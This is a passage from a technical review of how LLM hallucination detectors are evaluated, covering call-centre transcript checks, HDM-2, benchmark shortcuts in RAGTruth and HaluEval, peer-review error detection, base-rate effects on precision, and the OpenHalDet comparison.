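Ngo-Ho and colleagues attribute the open models' lower scores mainly to badly formatted output and unrequested explanations. They reused prompts optimised for GPT-4o, so new prompts might raise the scores even if the models got no better at spotting hallucinations. Model size was also a poor predictor of scores. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.74 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.75.

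The study was mainly about energy use. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 70 per cent less energy per request than the researchers estimated for GPT-4o, but in that energy-saving setup it took 50 seconds to write a verdict, compared with an estimated 0.6 seconds for GPT-4o.

The researchers warn that their results may not extend to planning, tool use or multi-turn reasoning, or to other prompt lengths, languages and subjects. They advise companies to repeat the test on their own applications. The study shows that several open models can reproduce most of GPT-4o's labels in one deployment, which is useful to a company that already trusts those labels.

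### Text similarity in a call centre

Darwish, Rashed and Khoriba (2025) tested a much narrower task in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations Using a Multi-Agent Framework*. The primary model had to turn a car-industry call centre's automatic transcripts, which were full of filler words and interruptions, into clean, punctuated dialogue without rephrasing anyone. The researchers therefore defined a hallucination as either a change of wording or a sentence given to the wrong speaker.

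The system works as follows:

1. The primary model, LLaMA-3-8B or Mistral-7B, rewrites the transcript.
2. A second model, Mistral-7B, passes the result to a fixed function and reports what the function returns. It gives no opinion of its own.
3. The function compares each fragment of the new text with the closest passage by the same speaker in the original.
4. If the similarity is below 80 per cent, the system sends the fragment back to the primary model for correction.
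5. The process stops when no fragment fails, or after two rounds.

The similarity score, known as Ratcliff–Obershelp, finds the longest stretch of text that two strings share, then repeats the search on either side of it. With K as the total number of matching characters and |S₁| and |S₂| as the lengths of the strings:

D = 2K / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

The researchers ran this system on 308 transcripts, which contained 3,680 fragments. The table shows the share of fragments below 80 per cent similarity.

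| Primary model | First draft | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32.6% | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.2% | 31.1% | 19.5% |

For LLaMA-3-8B, the number of flagged fragments fell from 1,200 to 174, the paper's headline result of an 85.5 per cent improvement in consistency. For Mistral-7B, the number fell by 67.7 per cent.

The main difficulty is that the same function triggers the corrections and scores their success. The primary model can score well by copying the original more closely, including the filler words it is supposed to remove. The researchers chose the 80 per cent threshold by looking through scores and sentence pairs. They report that most hallucinations fell below it, but not how many fell above it or how many correct fragments it flagged, so the function's sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated.

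A character count is also a poor measure of how serious a change is. Suppose a caller hears "The warranty lasts 3 years" and the model writes "The warranty lasts 5 years". The two sentences share 25 of their 26 characters, so D is 96 per cent and the fragment passes. A harmless rewording could easily score below 80 per cent. Even a perfect match shows only that the fragment is faithful to the automatic transcript, which had a median word error rate of 8.4 per cent.

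The paper's figures for the final round are also inconsistent. After two rounds, the 25th percentile of Mistral-7B's similarity scores was 74.6 per cent, so about a quarter of the scores were at or below that level. Yet the paper reports that only 19.5 per cent of the scores were below 80 per cent. The two figures can't describe the same set of fragments, so the size of the final improvement is uncertain.

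#### Did fragment length matter?

Darwish and colleagues conclude that the improvement did not seem to depend on the length of the text. They sorted the fragments into three groups and compared average similarity before and after the two rounds:

| Fragment length | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | 81.7 to 92.1 (+10.4) | 74.1 to 90.7 (+16.6) |
| 50 to 100 words | 77.2 to 86.3 (+9.1) | 67.4 to 82.7 (+15.3) |
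| Over 100 words | 74.5 to 84.7 (+10.3) | 68.1 to 75.2 (+7.1) |

The conclusion holds for LLaMA-3-8B, but Mistral-7B gained less than half as much on the longest fragments as on the shortest, and its score on the longest fell slightly in the second round. All three groups are also short. The source transcripts came in blocks of 150 words, so a comparison around 50 and 100 words gives no information about a 50-page document.

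#### Is the method "industry-agnostic"?

The paper describes its system as "industry-agnostic" and suitable for any field with a well-defined way of validating output. That reasonably describes the loop, in which a model writes an answer, a function checks it and the model tries again. A programmer could replace the similarity function with a compiler for code or an arithmetic check for invoices. The researchers also say that each field needs its own rules.

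The results do not carry over to every system that uses the same loop. Similarity works here because a good output is nearly identical to its source, but a question-answering assistant's good answers seldom are. If a customer asks to return a coat after 40 days, "No, it's too late" is correct but shares almost no wording with the refund policy, so the function would flag it. Darwish and colleagues tested one English-language call centre, and they acknowledge that its customers may not represent other markets and that medicine and law remain untested. The study shows that two small models followed a copying rule more closely when a program identified where they had broken it.

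### Four kinds of statement in company answers

A company assistant's answers often mix claims from a document with general knowledge and polite phrases. A validator that requires a source for every statement will raise many false alarms on such answers. In *HalluciNot*, Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with this by dividing statements into four types. They work for AIMon Labs, which sells hallucination detection, and built a detector called HDM-2 and a benchmark called HDMBench. The examples below apply their types to the refund desk.

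| Type | Example | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Context-based | "The refund limit is 30 days" | In the policy page given to the model |
| Common knowledge | "Wool can shrink in a hot wash" | In widely available sources |
| Enterprise-specific | "Our Leeds branch also accepts returns" | In company records that the model was not given |
| Innocuous | "I'd be happy to help" | Nowhere, since it makes no factual claim |

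#### How HDM-2 works

HDM-2 uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, as its base. It first compares the answer with the supplied documents and gives every token a hallucination score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores within each sentence. If h is the list of token scores in sentence s, f is the rule for combining them and t is the threshold, the sentences that need a further check are:

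G = {s : f(h) > t}

The choice of f can change whether a sentence is selected. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the maximum (0.9) selects the sentence but the average (0.37) does not. The maximum is better at finding one wrong number in a long sentence, but a single mistaken score is then enough to cause a false alarm.

A second classifier checks whether the selected sentences are common knowledge. It uses activations from the 25th layer of HDM-2's own base model, the layer that gave the highest accuracy on validation data. It does not need the primary model's activations, so HDM-2 can check a closed model. In the paper's example, the supplied text lists the members of the band Metallica but not its country. HDM-2 accepts the true claim that the band comes from the USA and flags the false claim that it comes from Canada. It also flags the claim that Lars Ulrich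 is a guitarist, because the text lists him as the drummer.

#### How the team built the data

Paudel and colleagues collected about 50,000 texts from public datasets, a private dataset bought from a vendor, and support tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. A language model wrote questions about the texts, and several open models wrote the answers. For a substantial share of the answers, the prompt told the model to hallucinate subtly. Another model, DeepSeek R1, then labelled each sentence as supported by the text, supported by general knowledge or hallucinated, and people checked a subset of the labels.

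A language model supplied most of HDMBench's labels, so it has some of the same weakness as the GPT-4o answer key. The errors written on request may also differ from those a model makes by accident. Some of the source texts come from companies, but the questions and answers do not come from real customers and assistants.

#### What the tests found

The strongest results are on RAGTruth, which has human labels. HDM-2 reached a precision of 87.0 per cent, a recall of 83.1 and an F1 of 85.0. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B had an F1 of 78.7, and a prompted GPT-4 Turbo had 63.4. GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9 per cent of the hallucinated answers, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. HDM-2 was trained on other examples from RAGTruth, so the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B is a fairer comparison than GPT-4 Turbo. HDM-2's performance varied by task, and it missed 31 per cent of the hallucinated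 summaries.

The researchers compared HDM-2 with GPT-4o and other models on common knowledge, using three datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 50.

| Dataset | HDM-2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True-False, short simple statements | 87.3 | 92.1 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 80.4 | 49.9 |
| HDMBench | 71.7 | 67.1 |

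The paper emphasises F1, which makes HDM-2's lead on HDMBench look larger, at 73.6 against 58.7. But that 73.6 is lower than both HDM-2's precision (74.8) and its recall (74.4). F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which always lies between the two, so the researchers must have calculated this figure another way.

The prompt may also have lowered GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o had to judge whether a sentence was a well-known fact and answer "Incorrect" if the information was obscure or disputed. A model that followed this instruction would reject a true but little-known statement. GPT-4o also had no training examples from these datasets, while HDM-2 had trained on part of each of the three. The results show that training a small model on this task helps, but not that HDM-2 has more world knowledge than GPT-4o.

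*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) reports less favourable results from an outside test of the released version of HDM-2 on four sets of questions and answers. HDM-2's AUROC was 88.0 per cent on the question-answering part of RAGTruth but 69.6 on HDMBench, AIMon's own benchmark. Three other detectors did better on HDMBench, the best reaching 76.3. One of the three was a rival detector that Ridder and colleagues were promoting, but the best score came from another group's detector. HDMBench may contain harder answers or less reliable labels than RAGTruth, and the AUROC alone can't show which.

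#### The types that remain unsolved

Published scores for HDM-2 cover only context-based and common-knowledge statements. The paper's comparison table lists it as handling enterprise-specific statements too, but the paper gives no test results for its proposed method, continuing to train the base model on a company's private documents. AIMon Labs' *Model Card for Hallucination Detection Model (HDM-2-3B)* says the released version cannot handle such statements and refers customers to a paid one.

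In the model card's example, an assistant summarises a hospital's clinical trials and adds that the hospital has led regional enrolment since 2020. The supplied text does not mention this, and the card classes it as enterprise knowledge. HDM-2 still flags the sentence as a hallucination, with a probability of 0.918. If the hospital's records support the claim, this is a false alarm, and a company's assistant could trigger many like it. The obvious remedy is to retrieve the missing record and give it to the validator, which would make the claim context-based.

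Innocuous phrases have no test results either. HDM-2 correctly lets two through in the same example, but two are too few to estimate how often it would flag a greeting. The card also gives lower F1 scores than the paper, with 83 rather than 85.0 on RAGTruth and 80 rather than 83.7 on TruthfulQA. It reports an average check time of about 0.2 seconds on a suitable graphics processor, which is fast enough for a live chat.

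### Why company tests are narrow, and what they add

Privacy is one reason company tests are so limited in scope. The company has about 9 million call-centre calls, but Darwish and colleagues can't publish the recordings because they contain customers' personal information. Other researchers therefore can't easily relabel the data, check it for mistakes or try a different validator on it.

Real errors can also be rare, as the 20 ungrounded replies in 1,000 suggest. To include more of them in the TRIVIA+ benchmark, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes selecting the answers that shared the least wording with human-written ones. This raised the share of hallucinations to about 35 per cent (1,123 of 3,224 examples). This method makes labelling more efficient but probably leaves out many errors that closely resemble a correct answer, such as a single wrong date.

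Labels cost money because someone has to read the evidence as well as the answer, and careful readers still disagree. The TRIVIA+ annotators had a kappa of 0.46, using a version of the measure for several annotators. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used only human labels for real conversations, and its three annotators labelled 800 answers in 400 dialogues. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) had two experts check a model judge on 60 turns from a company support system. The judge agreed with them on hallucination 88 per cent of the time, but with only 60 turns the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 78 to 94 per cent.

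One way to reduce human review is to have people check only the answers a validator flags. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), people reviewed the answers that a detector had flagged, while other language models reviewed those it had passed. The researchers discarded any passed answer on which the models disagreed with the detector. This method finds false alarms reliably, but a hallucination that both the detector and the other models miss will enter the data as a sound answer.

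Finding such misses requires reading many replies. If someone checked a random 100 of the 916 replies that GPT-4o labelled as grounded and found no errors, the true error rate among the 916 could still be as high as about 3 per cent. That would be about 27 replies, more than the 20 that GPT-4o flagged.

Even so, company tests contain things that public benchmarks often lack. The requests in the Ngo-Ho study include conversation history, function results and small talk, and the validator has to answer in a form the rest of the system can use. Most importantly, a company can estimate the base rate from a random sample of real traffic. A validator like the one at the refund desk, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, would have a precision of about 81 per cent at the 35 per cent base rate of TRIVIA+. At 2 per cent, which is GPT-4o's estimate for the deployed assistant,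 its precision would be about 14 per cent, so about six flags in seven would be false alarms, rather than the one in five expected from the benchmark.

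## What does a benchmark score depend on besides the validator?

A change of base rate alone can cut a validator's precision from 81 to 14 per cent, and sets of test cases differ in many other ways. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov argue that a score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together. Two scores are therefore comparable only if their benchmarks are similar enough. Their formula shows where the benchmark comes in:

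S(d; B) = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ) over the cases in B

It works as follows:

1. Each case has an input x (the customer's question), an answer y, evidence E (the refund policy) and a correct label ℓ.
2. The detector d reads the first three and returns an output, such as a risk score or a list of verdicts on claims.
3. A conversion rule, Π, puts this output into the form of the benchmark's labels. It might turn a risk score of 0.6 into a flag, or three verdicts on claims into one verdict on the answer.
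4. The metric μ compares the result with the correct label and gives a mark.
5. The score is the average mark.

In the formula, only d represents the validator. The benchmark's builders choose the cases and the labels, and whoever runs the test often chooses the conversion rule. F1 and AUROC do not strictly fit the formula, because they are calculated from the whole set of cases rather than by averaging separate marks, but they depend on the same choices.

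### Three ways in which benchmarks differ

Belikova and Rykov compare benchmarks by where the errors come from, what the labels distinguish and what unit is being judged. The table applies these three criteria to the refund desk.

| | Main options | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the errors | Natural | The assistant misreads the policy |
| | Semi-natural | Someone withholds the policy and asks the question anyway |
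| | Synthetic | Someone changes "30" to "45" in a correct reply |
| Distinctions in the labels | Hallucinated or not | "Wrong" |
| | Relation to the evidence | "Contradicted" or "not found" |
| | Kind of mistake | "Wrong number" |
| Unit judged | Whole answer | The full reply |
| | Claim | "The shop gives refunds for up to 45 days" |
| | Stretch of text | "45" |

Binary labels ("hallucinated" or "not hallucinated") can hide large differences between validators. One validator might catch contradictions and miss unsupported additions, while another does the opposite, and both could get the same score. Finer labels are easiest to produce for synthetic errors, because whoever inserted the error knows its type. *OptArgus* (2026) tested a system that checks mathematical optimisation models. In that test, a single naturally occurring case could contain several interacting errors, and closely related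 error subtypes were hard to tell apart.

The earlier reply about the coat, which made three unsupported claims, shows how the unit affects the score. Suppose a validator flags only the 45 days. If the benchmark judges whole answers, this is a complete success. If it judges claims by faithfulness, the validator has found one of three. If it counts only contradictions, the validator has found one of two, because the third claim, about five working days, was "not found" rather than contradicted.

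*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find errors that another model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. The models judged whole reviews first, then single sentences. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in per cent. The specificity figures follow from the other three rows.

| | Whole review | Single sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58 | 80 |
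| Sensitivity | 89 | 73 |
| Precision | 55 | 70 |
| Specificity | about 27 | about 84 |

A review averages about 27 sentences, so a model checking a whole review has many more chances to object than one checking a single sentence. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly three quarters of the sound reviews, though a reader might expect it to pass most of them based on the sentence-level figures alone.

### How far can the metric alone move a score?

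Belikova and Rykov measured the effect of the metric without testing any detector. They used 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which about 11 people marked the hallucinated words in each answer. They treated each person's marks in turn as a detector's output and compared them with either the text that a majority of the others had marked or all the text that at least one of the others had marked.

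| Metric | What earns credit | Majority reference | Reference with all marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | Identical start and end | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | Shared characters | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | A marked stretch that lies entirely inside the reference | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The human marks were the same throughout, but with the majority reference the score more than doubled when the metric changed from exact spans to characters. Suppose the marked span is "up to 45 days" in the reference and "45 days" in the validator's output. The exact-span score is 0 because the spans start at different points. All 7 of the validator's characters lie within the reference's 13, so the character F1 is 0.70. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose as an additional metric, is 1.

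Under their metric, a detector that marked only one character inside every reference stretch would score a perfect 1.000 while covering an average of 3.1 per cent of the text marked in the reference. They therefore recommend also reporting an overlap score.

In the same experiment, the average person's exact-span F1 against the majority was 0.29, so a validator with this seemingly low score on these answers would agree with the majority as closely as the average person did.

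### A shortcut in RAGTruth

A detector can also score well by recognising something that merely correlates with hallucinations in one dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, by Dubanowska and colleagues at Samsung, identifies such a shortcut in RAGTruth. RAGTruth combines three tasks: describing a business from structured data, answering questions from web passages and summarising news. The share of answers with a hallucination differs sharply between the tasks, so a detector can use the task to predict whether an answer contains one.

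| Primary model | Business descriptions | Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 28% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86% | 52% | 46% |
| Llama-2-13B | 95% | 40% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 38% | 65% |

The researchers wrote a rule that flags every business description and passes every other answer, without checking any facts. On the test answers from Llama-2-7B, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector, reached 0.733 in one version and 0.746 in another. ReDeEP examines the inside of the primary model to estimate how much that model relied on the supplied text and how much on knowledge stored during training.

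The rule's score follows from the hallucination rates. In the test answers these were 82 per cent for business descriptions, 35 per cent for questions and 34 per cent for summaries, or 123, 52 and 51 out of 150 each. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinated answers, a sensitivity of 54 per cent, and passes 197 of 224 sound ones, a specificity of 88 per cent. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the two:

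(0.544 + 0.879) / 2 = 0.712

ReDeEP scored much lower on each task than on the three combined. Its AUROC was 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, where guessing would score about 0.5. The combined score can be higher than all three because AUROC measures how often a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random sound one. When the two answers come from different tasks, a detector can often rank them correctly just by giving business descriptions higher scores.

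One task uses business data in JSON, and a simple classifier identified that task from the primary model's activations with an AUROC of 1.0. ReDeEP may not use the same signal, but its results within each task are weak, so its combined score across tasks is hard to credit to hallucination detection.

#### Results on other tasks and another dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained four kinds of classifier on Llama-2-7B's activations for one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.65 across the 24 combinations of classifier, training task and test task, and was below 0.57 in 22 of them.

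They also took detectors trained or tuned on all of RAGTruth and tested them on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. The first column of figures gives these results, and the second gives the results for detectors trained or tuned on SQuAD itself.

| Detector | From RAGTruth to SQuAD | Within SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Logistic regression | 0.514 | 0.686 |
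| Random forest | 0.503 | 0.658 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.485 | 0.668 |

Three of the four detectors could learn something useful from SQuAD, so the activations did contain a signal there, but what the detectors had learned from RAGTruth gave them almost no help in finding it. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since people labelled RAGTruth, while Llama-3-70B labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. But the cross-task results within RAGTruth, where people labelled everything, were also close to chance.

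### Can a validator that reads text take the same shortcut?

A text classifier trained on RAGTruth could learn the same shortcut, because its input includes the structured data in the prompt. This could affect HDM-2 and the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, so HDM-2's results by task are more informative than its overall F1.

A general model that is only prompted to validate answers has seen none of the labels, unless the benchmark was in its training data, so it can't have learned from them which task has the most errors. It also compares the text of the answer with the evidence instead of relying on one primary model's activations. The near-random results on SQuAD therefore don't suggest that a prompted validator would fail there too, though they don't show that it would succeed.

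In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen and colleagues at Amazon provide better evidence on this by testing text-reading validators on several benchmarks. One validator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with a fixed prompt, and another was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned separately for each benchmark. The table compares their results on HaluEval, which has synthetic errors, and on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which has natural errors. The base rates and specificities are calculated from the published scores.

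| | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | about 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sensitivity | 87% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, specificity | 76% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 |
| Mistral-7B, sensitivity | 99% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, specificity | over 99% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B, F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 |

Claude's F1 fell by a quarter because a smaller share of the answers were hallucinated, even though it recognised both hallucinated and sound answers about as well as before. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B, by contrast, went from missing almost nothing to missing 30 per cent of the errors. Claude's sensitivity did vary between benchmarks. It was 82 per cent on TRIVIA+ and 66 per cent on Dolly, which has only 100 questions.

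### Do inserted errors stand in for real ones?

Mistral-7B's near-perfect result on HaluEval suggests that the benchmark's synthetic wrong answers share features other than being false. GPT-3.5 Turbo was prompted to write these answers, and a fine-tuned model can learn to recognise how they are written. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that a score based only on word overlap between the wrong and right answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The paper's own activation-based detector scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but 0.62 when the primary model wrote the answers.

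Answer length can also be a shortcut for detecting hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods did, and that hallucinated answers also tended to be longer in HaluEval. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, length predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782, but only 0.449 for narrowly targeted questions, where all the answers were short.

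An answer's length is partly a real sign of hallucination, since a longer answer makes more claims and any of them could be wrong. However, a shop needs a validator that can tell "30 days" from "45 days", and length can't separate those answers.

Inserted errors can also have wrong labels. A model asked to hallucinate may write something true by mistake, and the supposedly sound original may already contain an error. Still, researchers can produce as many synthetic errors of each type as they need, at little expense. Their practical value for training depends on whether the validator also finds natural errors.

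#### Real errors in 1,161 peer reviews

HalluPeer is one of the few studies to test this directly. Lin and colleagues started with human-written reviews from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They listed 205 specific error types, such as giving the wrong year for a citation, and had Qwen3-32B rewrite single sentences to introduce them. An automatic check discarded any rewrite that left the meaning unchanged. They then fine-tuned detectors on the results.

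For the test on real errors, two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS reviews from 2024 with the papers under review, without using any detector's output. They found hallucinations in 20 reviews, a base rate of 1.7 per cent. Qwen3-32B flagged all 20 after being fine-tuned only on ICLR reviews with inserted errors.

The detector also wrongly flagged 252 of the 1,141 sound reviews, a false-positive rate of 22.1 per cent. A false-positive rate is the share of sound items that a detector wrongly flags, so its meaning depends on what counts as an item. Here the item is a whole review. If the same rate had applied to sentences, an average review would have produced about six false alarms.

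The detector flagged 272 reviews, 20 of them correctly, which is a precision of 7.4 per cent. Someone checking the flagged reviews would have to read more than 12 sound ones for each real error. The table compares the detector with models that were not trained on HalluPeer.

| Model | Real errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on inserted errors | 20 of 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
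| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 19 of 20 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 20 of 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt only | 17 of 20 | 3 | 85% |

The fine-tuned model found all 20 real errors, but Qwen3-32B had already found 19 without synthetic training, so the perfect detection rate is only limited evidence for that training. The main benefit of training was that it removed 85 false alarms. With only 20 real errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fine-tuned model's sensitivity extends down to about 84 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three errors, but most of its flags were right.

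The same fine-tuned detector had a precision of 87 per cent on NeurIPS reviews with inserted errors, but 7.4 per cent on real reviews. Most of the fall comes from the difference in base rates. About half of the reviews in the synthetic test contained an error, compared with 1.7 per cent of the real ones. The detector wrongly flagged about 13 per cent of the error-free reviews in the synthetic test. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, its precision at a base rate of 1.7 per cent would have been between 10 and 11 per cent. The rest of the fall comes from its higher false-positive rate on real reviews.

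A separate check suggests a similar precision. Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 real reviews and examined 200 consecutive flags by hand. Only 11 (5.5 per cent) were hallucinations. One of these reviews named the model Phi-3 when the paper had used Phi-2, and another said a method minimised a value that it was meant to maximise. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper.

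#### Errors written by other models

The detector might have learned to recognise Qwen3-32B's style rather than false statements. To test this, Lin and colleagues had two other models insert errors into reviews and gave those reviews to the detector trained on Qwen's errors. The table shows the detector's F1 for whole reviews, in per cent.

| Model that inserted the errors | NeurIPS reviews | ICLR reviews |
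|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 89.2 |

The small differences make it unlikely that the detector relies on patterns specific to one model's rewrites. But in all three cases a language model had rewritten the false sentences and people had written the sound ones, so a detector could still raise its score by recognising machine-edited text. One way to control for this would be to include machine rewrites that keep the original meaning and label them as sound. The HalluPeer pipeline already produces some of these but discards them.

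The results on real reviews make this somewhat less of a concern. The detector flagged every review with a real error but only 22 per cent of the sound ones, and recognising machine editing would not by itself explain that difference.

### Checks to make on a reported score

A reader can start by working out what a program with no skill would score. If p is the base rate, a program that flags everything has an F1 of:

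F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging every answer as hallucinated gives an F1 of 0.67 at a base rate of 50 per cent, 0.31 at 18 per cent and 0.03 at 1.7 per cent. ReDeEP's F1 on Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth answers was 0.70, when flagging everything would have scored 0.67. Similar comparisons with rules based on task type or length need only the data and a few lines of code.

The source of the test labels can matter as much. Chen and colleagues scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a few worked examples in its prompt, against two sets of labels for the same TRIVIA+ answers. Its F1 was 0.929 against labels from a language model and 0.692 against labels from people. Individual annotators were correct only about 77 per cent of the time after training, so the researchers collected several votes for each answer.

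Reports of a combined score should also give results for each task and at least one result from a dataset that wasn't used for training or tuning. Choosing even a few settings counts as tuning. With Llama-3-8B as the primary model, ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly was 0.622 when its settings were chosen for Dolly and 0.501 when they were chosen for RAGTruth.

Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend testing whether a detector handles negation. They cite earlier work in which negating the test sentences reduced one activation-based detector to chance-level performance. A company can run this test on a text-reading validator by changing "The limit is 30 days" to "The limit is not 30 days" and seeing whether the verdict changes.

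Finally, a reader can recalculate precision for the place where the validator will work. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and base rate p:

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 2 per cent of a shop's replies contain a hallucination and its validator catches 80 per cent of those replies. For at least half of its flags to be right, the validator can wrongly flag no more than about 1.6 per cent of sound replies. A reader can't tell from F1 or AUROC alone whether a validator can meet that limit.

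## Does a validator that works on one text task or subject work on another?

A validator's task changes when it has to check a different kind of output, for example if the validator at the refund desk starts checking summaries of customer calls. Its subject changes when the output is of the same kind but about something else, for example if a hospital uses it to check answers about medicines. Often both change at once, which makes a drop in performance hard to explain.

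| | New task: summaries of customer calls | New subject: answers about medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A long conversation instead of a short policy | A leaflet full of doses and exceptions |
| Vocabulary | Mostly the same | Drug names and clinical terms |
| Typical error | A slightly distorted complaint | A drug interaction that does not exist |
| Best threshold | Depends on how many claims a summary makes | Depends on how often the primary model is wrong about medicine |

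A trained validator learns to recognise the kinds of error in its training data, so it matters that typical errors vary by task and subject. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinated summaries tend to distort the source slightly, while answers based on retrieved documents often ignore those documents and contradict them. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and lists wrong drug interactions and invented trial results in medicine, and plausible but incorrect numbers in finance.

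The best threshold depends partly on the base rate. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, gave four small models 50 questions from each of three fields, and hallucinations were 37 times as common in one field as in another. Suppose a validator's risk score is an accurate probability at a base rate of p₁. If only the base rate changes, to p₂, the odds of a hallucination become:

new odds = old odds × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] ÷ [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

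If a validator is calibrated on a benchmark where half the answers are hallucinated, a score of 0.6 means a probability of hallucination of only 3 per cent at a shop where 2 per cent of answers are hallucinated. To flag only answers that are more likely than not to be hallucinated, the shop would have to set the threshold at 0.98. Moving the threshold fixes this problem fairly easily, because the validator still ranks the answers correctly. If AUROC falls as well, the validator has become worse at telling hallucinated answers from sound ones, and no new threshold will restore that ability.

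### Sixteen detection methods on 17 datasets

*OpenHalDet*, the June 2026 benchmark, covers more tasks than any other comparison in this section. It tests 16 detection methods on the same answers, which four open models gave to questions from 17 datasets. The table shows AUROC for three of the methods with Llama-3.1-8B as the primary model, followed by the best method for that model and for Qwen3-8B.

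| Scenario | Self-evaluation | SelfCheckGPT | SAPLMA | Best with Llama-3.1-8B | Best with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.810 | PRISM, 0.820 | SAPLMA, 0.809 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.780 | PRISM, 0.802 | MIND, 0.792 |
| News summaries | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.666 | PRISM, 0.677 | MIND, 0.674 |
| School mathematics | 0.798 | 0.810 | 0.833 | MIND, 0.841 | Self-evaluation, 0.773 |
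| Science problems | 0.659 | 0.526 | 0.699 | PRISM, 0.805 | MIND, 0.794 |
| Code | 0.687 | 0.554 | 0.712 | EigenScore, 0.721 | Self-evaluation, 0.645 |
| Tool calls | 0.629 | 0.665 | 0.932 | SAPLMA, 0.932 | SAPLMA, 0.898 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.505 | 0.661 | 0.682 | SelfCheckGPT (another version), 0.738 | MIND, 0.721 |

Self-evaluation asks the primary model whether its own answer is correct. SelfCheckGPT has the primary model answer the same question five more times and checks whether those answers contradict the original. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM train small classifiers on the primary model's activations, and EigenScore measures how much the activations vary between repeated answers.

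Validator rankings mostly do not hold across tasks and subjects. PRISM was best in four of the eight scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B but in none with Qwen3-8B, and on Qwen3-8B's code it had the lowest score of all, 0.521. SelfCheckGPT did well on mathematics but scored close to chance on science problems and code. The version tested relies on a classifier that looks for contradictions between ordinary sentences, which may explain its trouble with code. Tool calls were an exception, with SAPLMA and MIND taking the top two places for all four primary models.

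These results provide little evidence of how well a finished detector transfers, because the researchers split every dataset into training, validation and test sets and retrained the classifiers for each one. SAPLMA's 0.932 on tool calls shows that the method can learn to detect bad tool calls from labelled examples, but not that a version trained on question answering would detect them.

The scoring rule is also generous. A method that gives correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones would normally have an AUROC below 0.5, but the benchmark reverses the direction of its scores. Cherif found that three of six detection methods, including one that used a language model as a judge, ranked small models' answers the wrong way round. A company without labelled answers would not know to reverse the scores. The rule also inflates results on small test sets. One of the two code datasets had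 only 33 test answers. If 10 were of one class and 23 of the other, random guessing would average about 0.59 under this rule instead of 0.5.

None of the 16 methods has a separate model check the answer against the source document. Most of them estimate the primary model's uncertainty, which can be low even when the answer includes something that the article does not say. This may be why no method scored above 0.70 on news summaries with any of the four primary models. A validator agent that reads the article has information that these methods lack, so their scores are not an estimate of its performance.

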